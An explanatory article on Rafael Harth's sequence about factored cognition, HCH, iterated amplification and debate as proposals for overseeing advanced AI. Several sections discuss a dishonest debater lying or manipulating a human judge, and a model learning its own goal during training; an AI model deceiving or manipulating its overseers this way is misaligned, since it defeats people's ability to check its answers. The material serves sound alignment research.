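# Rafael Harth's Factored Cognition sequence: HCH, iterated amplification and debate

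## Factored cognition, the schemes built on it, and what counts as a subproblem

Factored cognition is a way of working on hard problems by splitting them into easier ones, then splitting those again until each piece is small enough for a person to answer directly. LessWrong's topic page *Factored Cognition* defines it as reasoning divided into "many small and mostly independent tasks". People who work on AI safety care about it because two proposals for training advanced AI systems, iterated amplification and debate, seem to need it. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Rafael Harth published a sequence of posts on whether factored cognition can support these proposals.

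### The training signal

Training an AI system requires a signal, some kind of score for what the system does. Sometimes this signal is easy to give at any level of skill. Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) uses the example of Go, where anyone who knows the rules can see who won, however strong the players were. The results of long-term economic decisions take years to arrive, too late to train on, so somebody has to estimate in advance how good a decision is. This becomes a problem once the system knows more about the matter than the person making the estimate. The Future of Life Institute's slides, *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), call this the "training signal problem" and explain that past the human level, a system's behaviour may be too complex for people to perform or judge.

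The difficulty varies by task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a system can copy them. They can't perform others but can recognise when they are done well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a judge to spot unaided. Pointing out a flaw may not help either, since the criticism can itself be flawed.

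Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training signal that rewards what the designers want, whatever the trained model then learns. Harth argues that training a language model only to predict the next word fails this test, because likely words needn't be useful or friendly. Rewarding a question-answering system when people like its answers also fails, since people can like a false answer. Harth reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as mainly defending one claim, that it is hard to define a training procedure that scales up and isn't outer-misaligned. On this view, the difficulty would still matter if progress were gradual, if an off switch kept working for years, or if AI took another half-century to overtake people, because someone would still have to know how to build an outer-aligned system. A reader, adamShimi, wanted more explanation of why these easier conditions don't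 help. Part of the answer is presumably that testing a system before release does little good if nobody can grade the test. Harth's main evidence is how long people took to come up with any formal scheme that isn't clearly misaligned. This is suggestive, but it mostly reflects what a small field had managed by 2020.

A scheme needs inner alignment as well as outer alignment, because a model can end up pursuing a goal of its own that merely fitted the signal during training. The scheme also has to compete with less careful methods, both in training cost and in the capability of the resulting system. Harth doesn't claim that amplification or debate is inner-aligned or competitive in these ways. Their appeal is that they *may* be outer-aligned, and in both, the method is to have the system in training help the people who are training it.

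### Iterated amplification and HCH

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification. Harth explains it using a character named Hannah, who is fairly smart and can answer questions up to some level of difficulty.

First, in the distillation step, a model called A1 learns to imitate Hannah's answers. A1 is slightly worse than Hannah but vastly faster, taking milliseconds to answer questions that would take her hours. Then, in the amplification step, Hannah uses A1 while she works. For example, she can multiply 987 by 123 without giving A1 the whole problem. She asks it for 987 times 100, 987 times 20 and 987 times 3, gets 98,700, 19,740 and 2,961, and adds these to get 121,401. A1 helps with harder questions in the same way, as if Hannah had a slightly dumber copy of herself that ran ten thousand times faster, and could think for much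 longer than she otherwise could.

A second model, A2, then learns to imitate Hannah with access to A1. Hannah swaps A1 for A2, a third model learns to imitate that pair, and so on. Each model A*k* imitates Hannah with access to A*k*−1, so only her helper improves from one round to the next. Performance should rise at every amplification and drop a little at every distillation, with a net gain over the two together. Harth calls it conceivable, "though by no means obvious", that performance keeps rising all the way to superintelligence.

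The safety argument is an induction. If Hannah is honest and distillation preserves honesty, then A1 is honest. Hannah is still honest when she has an honest helper, so A2 is honest too, and the same reasoning applies to each later model. The scheme treats distillation as a black box and assumes that it preserves alignment, without explaining how.

A2 imitates Hannah using A1, and A1 imitates Hannah. So, insofar as the imitations work, Hannah with A2 behaves like Hannah consulting many Hannahs, who each consult many more. Extending this forever gives HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an idealised tree of people, called nodes, who each have one question and a fixed time to answer it. A node's clock stops whenever she asks the nodes below her a question, so from her point of view the answers come back instantly.

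HCH could play perfect chess. The top node asks how the game goes after each legal move, the nodes below do the same for each reply, and so on until the tree has searched the whole game. A model trained by iterated amplification could not do this, because distillation has to fit a slow system's work into a fast one, which is possible only where a better algorithm gets the same answers with less computation. HCH is therefore the target of amplification as long as it doesn't rely on brute force.

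All this depends on the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, which Harth informally states as the claim that each question splits into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Repeated splitting should eventually produce questions that a smart person can settle in fifteen minutes. Suppose Hannah has A8, which can handle "super hard" questions, and she faces a "super-duper hard" one. She needs a handful of subquestions, each at most super hard, that together determine the answer. If the hypothesis fails for that one jump in difficulty, progress may stop there, even if every other jump would have been fine. Progress may also stop if a good split exists but Hannah isn't smart enough to find it. That possibility later led Harth to give each scheme its own version of the hypothesis, and it is one motivation for debate.

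### Debate

Debate leaves splitting the problem to the AI. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge has to think only about passports, rather than beaches, average temperatures and everything else that bears on the choice. Alice can't save her case by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because an agent that changes its line of argument loses. The approach rests on the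 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for any given setting.

In a more structured game that Harth describes, one agent presents an argument as a chain of steps, and the opponent picks the step she says is wrong. The first agent breaks that step into smaller ones, the opponent picks again, and they continue until the remaining step is simple enough for Hannah to check. If it's false, the whole argument fails. If it's valid, Hannah accepts the whole argument, including the parts she never looked at, because the opponent could have disputed any step and chose one that was valid. This inference depends on the opponent's skill, since a weak opponent might miss the real mistake.

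Complexity theory gives some idea of which problems debate could solve. The analysis replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H checks a single proposed answer, it can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent can reply once, H can settle statements of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that for the question q, Alice has a move x that H accepts whatever response y Bob gives. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can also grow polynomially and both sides play perfectly, debate solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

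For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to some huge number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way and Bob picks again, until a single number is left. This takes about n rounds for a range of 2ⁿ numbers. The judge does some addition and subtraction and checks whether the last number is prime.

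Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because real judges are people and real agents don't play perfectly. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. It saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents tried to convince it what the digit was. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debate can therefore make a weak judge more accurate, at least when the judge is a program and the evidence consists of pixels that the agents can't falsify.

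Harth quotes Irving's remark that a debate transcript corresponds to a single path through the tree of amplification. Amplification works on one question and the subquestions directly below it, while a debate runs from the top of the tree to the bottom. The length of a path depends on the depth of the tree, which grows only with the logarithm of its size, so transcripts could stay short even for very hard questions. However, every debate needs a verdict from a person, which is too expensive for training at scale, so a second model has to learn to imitate the judge. People also have to pick the right winner for debaters at every level of competence, from zero to superintelligence.

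### What the splitting is for

Factored cognition serves outer alignment by making each human judgement easy enough to trust. In a later post, Harth says people tend to mistake it for a way to make AI systems smarter. Hannah with a helper does outperform Hannah alone, but a designer who only wanted capability could use a more straightforward scheme, closer to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself.

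In amplification, the inductive argument for honesty holds because Hannah does the work at every step, using subquestions she chose herself. For debate, Harth suggests imagining the game without anything after the first agent's opening statement. That would leave an ordinary question-answering machine and a human who must judge whether a superhuman answer is good, a judgment the rest of the game is meant to make manageable.

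Capability still matters, however. If hard questions can't be broken into subproblems, the first problem with amplification, on Harth's account, is that the models stop improving, and a safe scheme that stops improving early will lose to an unsafe one that doesn't. This is why so much of the sequence is about whether HCH can solve hard problems at all.

### The sequence

Harth wrote the sequence as "a single person who just finished a master's degree" (*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, 2020). Ought, which introduced the term "factored cognition", had at least five people who had worked on the subject for several years, mostly by running experiments. Harth used mathematics, and introspection for the parts about how people think, without running any experiments. The aim was to approach the same problem from a different angle, and Harth knew of virtually no overlap with Ought's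 published work.

The sequence has eight posts, dated here according to LessWrong. The two prologue posts are the guide to amplification and debate, from 15 November 2020, and *Hiding Complexity*, from 20 November. The preface and the first of five numbered posts were both published on 30 November. That first numbered post and the second, from 7 December, build a formal model. The third, a short post from 13 December, deals with misunderstandings. The last two, from 20 December and 24 January 2021, cover the human's role in amplification and debate, and whether the human's task "remains feasible" as the problems get harder, in the words of the sequence's page, *Factored Cognition*. According to the preface, Harth planned a sixth numbered post for the conclusions, but he put them in the fifth.

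### Short answers

Hannah can only hand over subproblems if they exist, and *Hiding Complexity* is about what makes something a subproblem. An hour spent thinking about a hard problem is progress only if you learn something, and whatever you learn could probably count as the solution to *some* problem. This may mean that you were solving subproblems throughout the hour, although most people would say that thinking about a hard problem is different from solving a well-defined part of it.

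Harth says the difference is the length of the solution, meaning only the information that matters for the larger problem. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour comes away with ideas about many possible moves, and probably can't write them all down briefly. Someone who instead asks how good it would be to move the bishop to e5 may find that the move loses, and can simply report "Be5 is terrible." The analysis may have been long, but nobody else needs to see it.

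For a larger example, suppose a software project needs 900,000 lines of code and an amateur can write 50 working lines in an hour. That makes 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred amateurs at 30 hours a week. Harth thinks this estimate is too low by at least a factor of 20, because every piece of code becomes harder to write as the number of other pieces it has to fit in with grows. Now suppose the project splits into three parts of 300,000 lines each, with small interfaces that specify how one part deals with another but not how the other part works. Each team then faces a 300,000-line project plus two short specifications, so writing all 900,000 lines takes only slightly more than three times as much work as writing 300,000. On this view, a good decomposition hides a lot of complexity. Harth adds that real projects seldom split so cleanly and that finding the split is part of the work.

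This matters for amplification because Hannah's model has no memory and can give only short answers. She has to find questions whose answers fit in a short message, and can't tell the model to make some progress on the problem and then make some more.

One commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose a function f produces long strings, and the task is to compute XOR(f(a), f(b)), where XOR compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The natural split is to compute f(a) and f(b) separately, then combine them. Both results are long, but these still look like good subproblems because combining the results is simple. The commenter proposed judging a decomposition by the total effort of solving the problem that way. Long answers would add to that effort, as would questions that take a long time to write down and work repeated across subproblems. Even passing on a full record of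 an hour's thought would count as a division into subproblems, though probably an inefficient one.

Harth granted that the post was possibly "not quite right", which "might be a big deal" because the rest of the sequence relied on it so heavily. A partial defence was that the final answer in the example is as long as the intermediate ones, so their length is hardly a fault of the decomposition. A split with shorter results also exists. One helper computes the left half of the final string, another computes the right half, and someone joins them, so each helper's result is half as long. Harth replied that whether these new subproblems are harder depends on f.

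Which split is better depends on how f computes its output, and this supports the commenter. Let C be the work needed to compute f once, so that the natural split takes 2C plus a simple comparison at the end. If f builds its output piece by piece, half the output takes half the work. Under Harth's split, each helper then does C/2 of work on f(a) and C/2 on f(b). The total is again 2C, and Harth's split is better because the messages are shorter. But suppose f scrambles its input so thoroughly that you can't get any part of the output without doing the whole calculation. Then each helper has to compute both f(a) and f(b) in full, and the total is 4C. The answers are the same length in both cases, so Harth's split scores better both times on a measure based on length alone, even though it doubles the work in the second case.

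Algorithm designers face the same trade-off. *Divide and Conquer*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes an "easy split", where most of the work goes into combining the results, from an "easy merge", where each part produces a portion of the output. The commenter's decomposition is roughly an easy split and Harth's is an easy merge, and neither is better in general. *The cost of breaking things down and putting them back together* takes a view close to the commenter's, counting the cost of dividing a task into subroutines and integrating them afterwards as well as the cost of writing each one. Another reader makes a similar point in a complaint about the software analogy. If a pizza chain wants an app for two kinds of phone, and the two teams ignore each other's work, the second team has to redo design work that it could have copied. The complexity that a small interface hides includes useful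 work like this.

So total effort is the better measure for comparing decompositions. But length matters more than the commenter's proposal suggests, because HCH limits how long a message can be. A node can't receive a million-bit string by spending more effort. The XOR task isn't really a fair test of this limit, since its final answer is also too long for a short message. A fairer test would ask only whether f(a) and f(b) are identical. The final answer is then one word, but the natural split still produces two strings that are too long to send. Asking separately whether the left halves match and whether the right halves match keeps the messages short, even if it means computing everything twice. Under that limit, Harth's criterion identifies which decompositions are possible, and total effort can be used to choose among them.

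Neither measure gives Hannah a way to *find* the decomposition. When a reader asked whether factored cognition can solve exactly those questions whose subject a human could learn, Harth said no, because decomposition adds overhead and people often can't split a topic well until they have thought about it a lot. In the final post, Harth writes that *Hiding Complexity* took the perspective of someone who already understands the problem and only has to pick the best of several ways to split it. An agent in a debate may well be in that position, but a person in an HCH tree has to come up with the subquestions before understanding the problem.

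## When ideal debate succeeds, and why HCH needs more

Harth's formal model makes this difference between the two schemes precise. HCH is the idealised form of amplification, so Harth builds an idealised form of debate to compare with it, using a strict definition of what it means to explain something.

### The rules of Ideal Debate

An explanation for a statement s is a list of statements (s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁) whose last item, which Harth calls the implication statement, is "s₁, …, sₙ imply s". s follows trivially from the list, so anyone who disputes s has to dispute at least one of the items. Harth treats "explanation" and "decomposition" as synonyms. In HCH, a node's explanation for her answer consists of the questions she asked, the answers she got and whatever she worked out herself.

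Ideal Debate is a strict version of the game in which an opponent keeps picking the step to be broken down. The first agent opens with an answer and an explanation, and the second agent points to one item. The first agent then either explains that item or ends the debate, which it must eventually do. Hannah, who is now the judge, tries to verify the last item the second agent picked. The first agent wins if she succeeds. Otherwise the second agent wins, even if Hannah is merely uncertain, and Harth told one reader that even 80% confidence counts as uncertain. Hannah is an ordinary person, while both agents are as powerful as agents can be.

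The second agent can point to the implication statement like any other item. Harth decided against a special move for denying an implication because there is no sharp line between implications and facts. "There are infinitely many prime numbers" feels like a fact, but it follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about it is technically about implications at every step.

One reader couldn't judge the final line of Harth's sample debate about primes because it used letters defined in earlier lines. Harth agreed that a statement is more than its string of words and may need any amount of context. Hannah can still avoid most of the argument. If the first agent says that a function with two useful properties exists, and the second agent doesn't challenge this, Hannah never has to see how the function is constructed, which might take pages. Good subproblems hide complexity in the same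 way.

### Cognition Spaces and Debate Trees

A Cognition Space is a pair (S, d). S is the set of all statements that a given human, such as Hannah, recognises, and d assigns each statement a positive number for how hard it is for her to verify. Most people can understand the claim that any finite set of primes can be used to construct a prime outside the set, but verifying it is much harder. A different judge would have a different Cognition Space. Since only relative difficulty matters, Harth sets the scale so that the hardest statement Hannah can verify has difficulty 1.

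A maximally powerful first agent can plan its response to every possible challenge before the debate starts. Harth calls this plan a Debate Tree. The answer is at the root, and each statement in the tree has at most one explanation below it. If a statement has no explanation, the first agent would end the debate there and let Hannah judge. Once the tree is fixed, the second agent only has to choose a path through it.

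If the first agent is honest, the second agent's only hope is to reach a true statement that Hannah fails to verify, so it heads for the hardest one. The first agent knows this and picks the tree whose hardest final statement is as easy as possible. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis for Ideal Debate says that this is always good enough. For every question in some set, with T ranging over the Debate Trees for the correct answer and s over the final statements of T,

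min_T max_s d(s) ≤ 1.

Take the claim that 987 × 123 = 121,401, and suppose its difficulty for Hannah is 3, too hard to verify in one go. The first agent could offer this explanation, with invented difficulties:

| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| 987 × 100 = 98,700 | 0.1 |
| 987 × 20 = 19,740 | 0.5 |
| 987 × 3 = 2,961 | 0.4 |
| 98,700 + 19,740 + 2,961 = 121,401 | 0.7 |
| These four items imply that 987 × 123 = 121,401 | 0.3 |

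The second agent's best move is to point to the sum. Hannah can verify it because its difficulty, 0.7, is below 1, so the first agent wins without her checking the multiplications. The first agent could also have subtracted 13 × 123 from 1,000 × 123, but that plan is worse if checking 13 × 123 = 1,599 has a difficulty of 0.9 for Hannah.

Harth's definition of a path needs a small repair. As written, it lets a path stop at any statement, including the answer itself. Every tree would then be at least as hard as its root, so explanations could never reduce the difficulty. The model works if paths can stop only at statements the tree leaves unexplained, and the rules of the game already imply this restriction.

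### The theorem

Harth also gives a bottom-up description of what debate can handle. Let D(0) be the set of statements that Hannah can verify directly, those with difficulty at most 1. D(1) contains D(0) and every statement that has an explanation drawn entirely from D(0). D(2) adds every statement that has an explanation drawn entirely from D(1), and so on. D is the union of all these sets.

In the example, 987 × 123 = 121,401 is in D(1). If Hannah were worse at adding and the sum had difficulty 1.3, the first agent would have to explain the sum as well. It could say that 98,700 + 19,740 = 118,440, that 118,440 + 2,961 = 121,401, and that these two together imply the sum. If Hannah can check each of these statements, the sum is in D(1) and the original claim is in D(2).

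The theorem states that the hypothesis for Ideal Debate holds for a set of questions exactly when all their correct answers are in D. The proof shows, by induction on the depth of the tree, that D(k) contains exactly the statements the first agent can defend with a tree at most k explanations deep.

For k = 0, the first agent gives no explanation, so it wins only if Hannah can verify the statement directly, which is how Harth defines D(0). Now suppose the claim holds for some k. Any statement in D(k+1) has an explanation whose items are all in D(k), so each item has a working tree of depth at most k. Attaching these trees below the statement gives a working tree of depth at most k+1. Conversely, removing the root of a working tree of depth at most k+1 leaves a working tree of depth at most k for each item in the explanation. All the items are therefore in D(k), so the statement at the root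 is in D(k+1).

Harth takes this to mean that debate is well behaved in the limit. The two powerful agents have opposing goals, yet the outcome can be described without mentioning either of them. But the theorem follows fairly directly from its definitions, and it doesn't establish which answers are in D. Whether a good answer about trade policy breaks down into pieces that Hannah can check depends on her and on the subject. Harth says the formal posts probably held no huge surprises, and he defends them mainly as a guard against thinking the setup is clear when it isn't. His own first attempt at a formalism looked different and, he thinks, was wrong.

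The result also depends on both agents being maximally powerful. A weaker first agent might miss the best explanation, which would shrink the set of answers that debate can handle. A weaker second agent might miss the hardest item, which would enlarge the set. Harth doesn't know whether these effects cancel out, even though the same model plays both sides. The enlargement is of little value, since an agent that overlooks hard items may overlook false ones too. *Debate update* describes arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaws in them. Harth's model of debate also leaves out ambiguity, whereas in a real debate the meaning of a word can shift between steps. The analysis so far also assumes that the first agent is honest.

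### A dishonest first agent

Under the hypothesis, the first agent *can* win by being honest, but it might also be able to win by lying. An agent that could do both would presumably choose whichever was easier or safer.

Suppose the first agent defends 121,501 as the answer to 987 × 123. It might claim that 987 × 20 = 19,840, which makes the products add up to 121,501, or it might give the correct products and get the sum wrong. Some item on the list must be false, because if every item were true, including the one that says the others imply the answer, the answer would be true as well. The second agent points to the false item. If the first agent explains that item, the explanation must also contain a falsehood, and the second agent points to it. So whenever the debate stops, Hannah is looking at a false statement.

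A lie therefore wins only if Hannah accepts a false final statement, so safety depends on her never doing this. The difficulty numbers don't help here, because they measure how hard it is to verify what is true, not how convincing a falsehood can be. Harth has conflicting intuitions about whether Hannah can be fooled. She should accept only simple statements, so the liar needs a false statement that looks simple and obviously true, which sounds extremely hard to find. But this is a contest of wits between a person and a possibly superintelligent opponent.

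One reader doubted that the judge could be strict enough outside formal mathematics, where few statements are 100% true. This is a serious problem for the model. If an explanation has 20 independent items, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%, even when the implication is beyond doubt. The second agent may know which item is false, but it can only point to it, and to Hannah that item still looks 95% likely. If she accepts such claims, she will accept many bad arguments, but if she rejects them, honest agents will lose on most questions about the real world. The reader suggested that both agents take turns as the arguer and that, if Hannah accepts both of their final statements, the agent with the shorter path wins. This would favour simple arguments, which can also be wrong.

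Harth also worried that the second agent can't speak up in Ideal Debate, as an opponent can in ordinary debate. He strongly suspected that running literal Ideal Debate would be "a recipe for disaster", because the first agent could abandon the format and use its statements to manipulate the judge. The judge couldn't stop the game either, since only the first agent decides when it ends. Harth thought the judge would at least need a way to declare a winner early, and the second agent would probably need a way to say that manipulation is going on. Stricter rules give stronger guarantees in theory but leave the judge more exposed to manipulation. Harth was still inclined to get as close to Ideal Debate as these concerns allow.

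### What HCH has to do for itself

Harth compares the first agent in Ideal Debate to a professor choosing how to present a known result, and an HCH node to a student who still has to work it out.

This makes no difference for 987 × 123, which both would split in the same way, but it matters a lot for proving that there are infinitely many primes. The neat proof relies on the claim that any finite set of primes yields a new prime, and many people who don't know the proof would never think to ask about that.

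In Harth's toy example, a true answer has n possible explanations, each consisting of one statement and one implication. Both have difficulty 1 in one explanation and difficulty 10¹⁰⁰ in all the others. A node finds the answer if she comes across an explanation with a total difficulty of at most 100, and she has time to look at 100 explanations picked at random. Only the easy explanation qualifies, so her chance of success is 100/n, which is 1% for n = 10,000 and approaches zero as n grows. The first agent in Ideal Debate searches all the explanations and wins every time.

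People don't choose subquestions at random, so the 1% isn't an estimate. The example only shows that an easy explanation can exist without a node finding it. A tree of nodes could also divide the search, with 100 nodes looking at 100 different explanations each, but Harth rules out this kind of brute force. HCH doesn't need the most elegant proof, and it can try an enormous number of wrong approaches first. Harth didn't know whether it would eventually find a correct proof. For the two schemes to succeed or fail together, finding a proof would have to get harder at the same rate as understanding one, and this is far from obvious.

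HCH has no theorem like the one for debate. Debate can be described formally because the human decides only at the end. In HCH, the human splits questions and thinks about them at every node, and abstracting all this away leaves nothing to model. Harth tried to write a more informative statement, then removed it from the post and settled for a trivial one: given a particular human, time limit and message format, HCH can solve every question in the set.

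The schemes, then, differ mainly by a decomposition oracle, an imagined helper that always supplies the best way to split a question. An HCH tree that proves a theorem leaves a record much like a Debate Tree, only larger and less elegant. If every node could consult the oracle, the two would be almost identical, and Harth thinks it is almost fair to describe debate as HCH plus a decomposition oracle. But the best way to split a question depends on its answer, so a helper that always supplied the best split would in effect have to know the answer already.

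Harth concludes that it makes no sense to speak of *the* Factored Cognition Hypothesis, because no single requirement fits both HCH and ideal debate. He considers this a conservative claim, although it contradicts what he had heard from other people.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

The same split appears in the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, where the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes a strong hypothesis from a weak one. Under the strong hypothesis, a human can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly. Under the weak hypothesis, a suitable tree of subquestions only has to exist for every question that has a correct answer. The human must be able to verify the answers at the bottom of the tree, and to verify each higher answer assuming the ones below it are correct.

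HCH and iterated amplification need the strong hypothesis. Debate needs only the weak one, but its debaters must be powerful enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the human and more of the AI.

Shah's weak hypothesis is close to Harth's hypothesis for Ideal Debate, but it adds that the human never verifies a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Harth's version omits this condition, and a dishonest first agent would exploit the omission. Shah also points out that a debate of limited length needs a tree of limited depth. Harth's theorem sets no such limit, so an answer may be in D even if any debate that could reach it would be too long to hold. Shah thought the weak hypothesis was presumably false once it required every question to have a tree below some fixed depth.

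### Demski's case for debate without either

Demski wasn't sure that HCH was the right standard for a good answer, or that debate would approximate it, so he wanted a reason to trust debate that didn't depend on either claim. His argument starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome is terrible by our values, there is some way to explain to us why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and extends the conjecture to arguments, so that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad attempt at a defeater. Debate is then meant to protect the judge from being fooled, and any extra problem-solving power is a bonus.

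Demski illustrates the danger with a person who uses an AI to plan a travelling salesman's route and approves any route the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. This judge could verify a short route but doesn't. Demski assumes that she will correct the mistake once someone explains it to her, but in Ideal Debate only the first agent can explain anything to her.

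His version of the game scores each turn separately. A player gets 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the opponent loses 2. In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second AI then concedes, and both have a score of −1.

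The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten player will concede rather than lie. Suppose a lie earns 1 point now, the debate ends immediately afterwards with probability p, and otherwise the opponent refutes the lie. With a penalty of 1, the lie is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so the player always gains by lying. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 2p − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

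Shah replied that this could lead an honest player to concede to a lie at once, because they would do worse by refuting it if they expect another convincing lie in response. He also argued that if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing defeater, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game then distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski accepted that he had little reason left to prefer his scoring rule.

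Shah had argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied the weak hypothesis, so that factored cognition was involved after all. Demski replied by asking what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no tree of arguments, however large, could establish it, even if every bad argument about Plato's lunch had a defeater. Shah explained that by "correct" he had meant something like the answer people could justifiably believe, which here would be that nobody can know. In the end he made a concession too, agreeing that the assumption didn't seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

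They also had different rules in mind. Demski imagined a player who claims that 2 + 2 = 5. When asked which step of the opponent's proof is wrong, the player says it doesn't know, since finding the mistake might take a long search, and challenges the opponent to find the false assumption in the argument for 5. If the opponent accepts, that argument can keep splitting forever, and the contradiction is never exposed. Shah preferred rules that make each side examine the other's argument. Ideal Debate avoids the problem because the second agent has no way to offer an argument, but for the same reason that agent can't warn Hannah that she is being manipulated.

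So Demski's case doesn't need factored cognition, but truth must still have some advantage. Shah thought that at least some good arguments must have no convincing defeater. Demski wasn't willing to assume this, since people might be open to manipulation on any subject. He relied instead on the hope that good lies are harder to find than good refutations while the agents are still in training. He admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this, and that spelling the argument out had left him somewhat less convinced by debate.

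## Why Harth doubted HCH more than debate

The human at an HCH node has to find her own subquestions, so her success depends on how people think, and some of the best thinking doesn't seem to break into parts. Rohin Shah made this objection on a podcast, citing the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. As Shah tells it, Ramanujan would ask himself what form the answer to a hard problem should take, decide on a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator), ask himself which one, and have the answer. Shah thought this didn't sound very decomposable because it seemed to need "magic flashes of intuition". Harth's fourth numbered post replies to this objection.

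### Intuition and cognitive primitives

Harth concludes that "intuition" is a word for results we can't explain afterwards, not a separate way of thinking. He thinks the usual definition, knowing something without conscious reasoning, is too broad. People catch balls without consciously working out where they will land, and they know that 5 × 8 = 40 without calculating, but nobody calls either intuition. He also imagines someone who feels at once that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. The proof can't have caused the feeling, but from then on she will cite the proof and stop mentioning intuition. How she reached the belief hasn't changed, but she can now explain it.

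This doesn't rescue factored cognition. If anything, Harth thinks, all thinking is like Ramanujan's, because people are aware of the results their brains produce but not of the work behind them. He borrows the term "cognitive primitive" from TurnTrout, another LessWrong writer, to describe an operation that feels like a single step. People have different primitives. A programmer simply knows that 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while most people would have to keep doubling, and even the last doubling might take them three steps (500 + 500, then 12 + 12, then the sum). A chess professional sees at a glance how promising a position is. Ramanujan had primitives for things that most people couldn't do in a month.

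A scheme can't split a primitive, so it has to help people form new ones or work with the ones they have. New primitives usually come from talent and from seeing many examples. Harth doubts that the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field is literally true, but a node with one hour couldn't do even a hundredth of that. Designers could fill the tree with experts, who would bring better primitives but couldn't add many more. Shah describes a similar difficulty in Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. In his example, a group of people who don't know differential geometry have to solve the last problem in a textbook on it, but each person has only ten minutes, which is too short to read the book.

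In the doubling example, though, someone who lacks the primitive for 2¹⁰ still gets the right answer by a longer route. So a missing primitive stops HCH only if no chain of ordinary steps can replace it, or if nobody in the tree would find the chain. Harth doesn't show that expert judgement generally meets either condition. He makes his main case against HCH in the last post, where he looks at what people do when they think for a long time.

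### An hour and a hundred years

Few people have a primitive for 12 × 17. Someone who does it in her head might think of 10 × 17 = 170, then 2 × 17 = 34, then 204. Her first step reduces the exercise to an easier one. Harth thinks the same happens with vaguer problems, such as choosing a Christmas present for a friend, where people ask themselves what her hobbies are or what she has complained about lately. On this view, ordinary thinking is already factored cognition, and so is coming to understand a problem.

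Harth then compares one person thinking about a problem for a hundred years with a node at the top of an HCH tree who has an hour. Both split the problem, and both can choose each new question using everything they have learned so far. Even so, someone might well expect superintelligent answers only from the first. Harth finds two differences that could matter, which he calls the alternating problem and the translation problem.

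### The alternating problem

In her hour, the node can switch between asking questions and using the answers only a limited number of times, while the long thinker can do so millions of times. But the node gets a complete answer to each question at once, as long as the question isn't too hard for the tree, while the long thinker may make only a little progress on each of hers. The comparison therefore depends on how much one answer helps.

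In Harth's model, a question q has a difficulty d(q), and the node solves it once her progress y reaches d(q). Suppose first that every answer adds a fixed fraction c of the difficulty. With c = 0.1, ten answers would then be enough for any question at all, and HCH could go on to harder and harder ones without limit. Harth tests this on three problems:

- Write 1/(a + bi) in the form u + vi.
- Prove that T² + T + I is never nilpotent for an operator T on R⁷.
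- Decide whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Asking how to make the denominator real almost solves the first problem. Asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step toward solving the second. For the third, Harth suggests asking for the smallest proven gap between primes, but expects the answer to be almost no help.

The third problem is Goldbach's conjecture, although Harth calls it the twin prime conjecture. His question about gaps better suits the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. Goldbach's conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, when 新智元's *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026) reported that volunteers in China were organising AI agents on thousands of computers to attack it. 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already proved a weaker statement, that every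 even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Goldbach's conjecture would imply this result, because a prime has exactly one prime factor. But the result doesn't imply the conjecture, because the two numbers needn't be primes. For example, 8 and 12 have three prime factors each.

Harth's test is a little unfair, because he picks a good question for the first problem and poor ones for the other two. Someone who asked whether T has a real eigenvalue would have done most of the work on the second. But you have to understand that problem fairly well before you think of asking about eigenvalues. Harth's preferred model accounts for this by having every answer add a fraction c of the *current* progress, because people who understand more ask better questions. One of his examples is a chess player who studies several lines, notices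 that the same enemy bishop traps her queen in most of them, and only then asks how to deal with the bishop.

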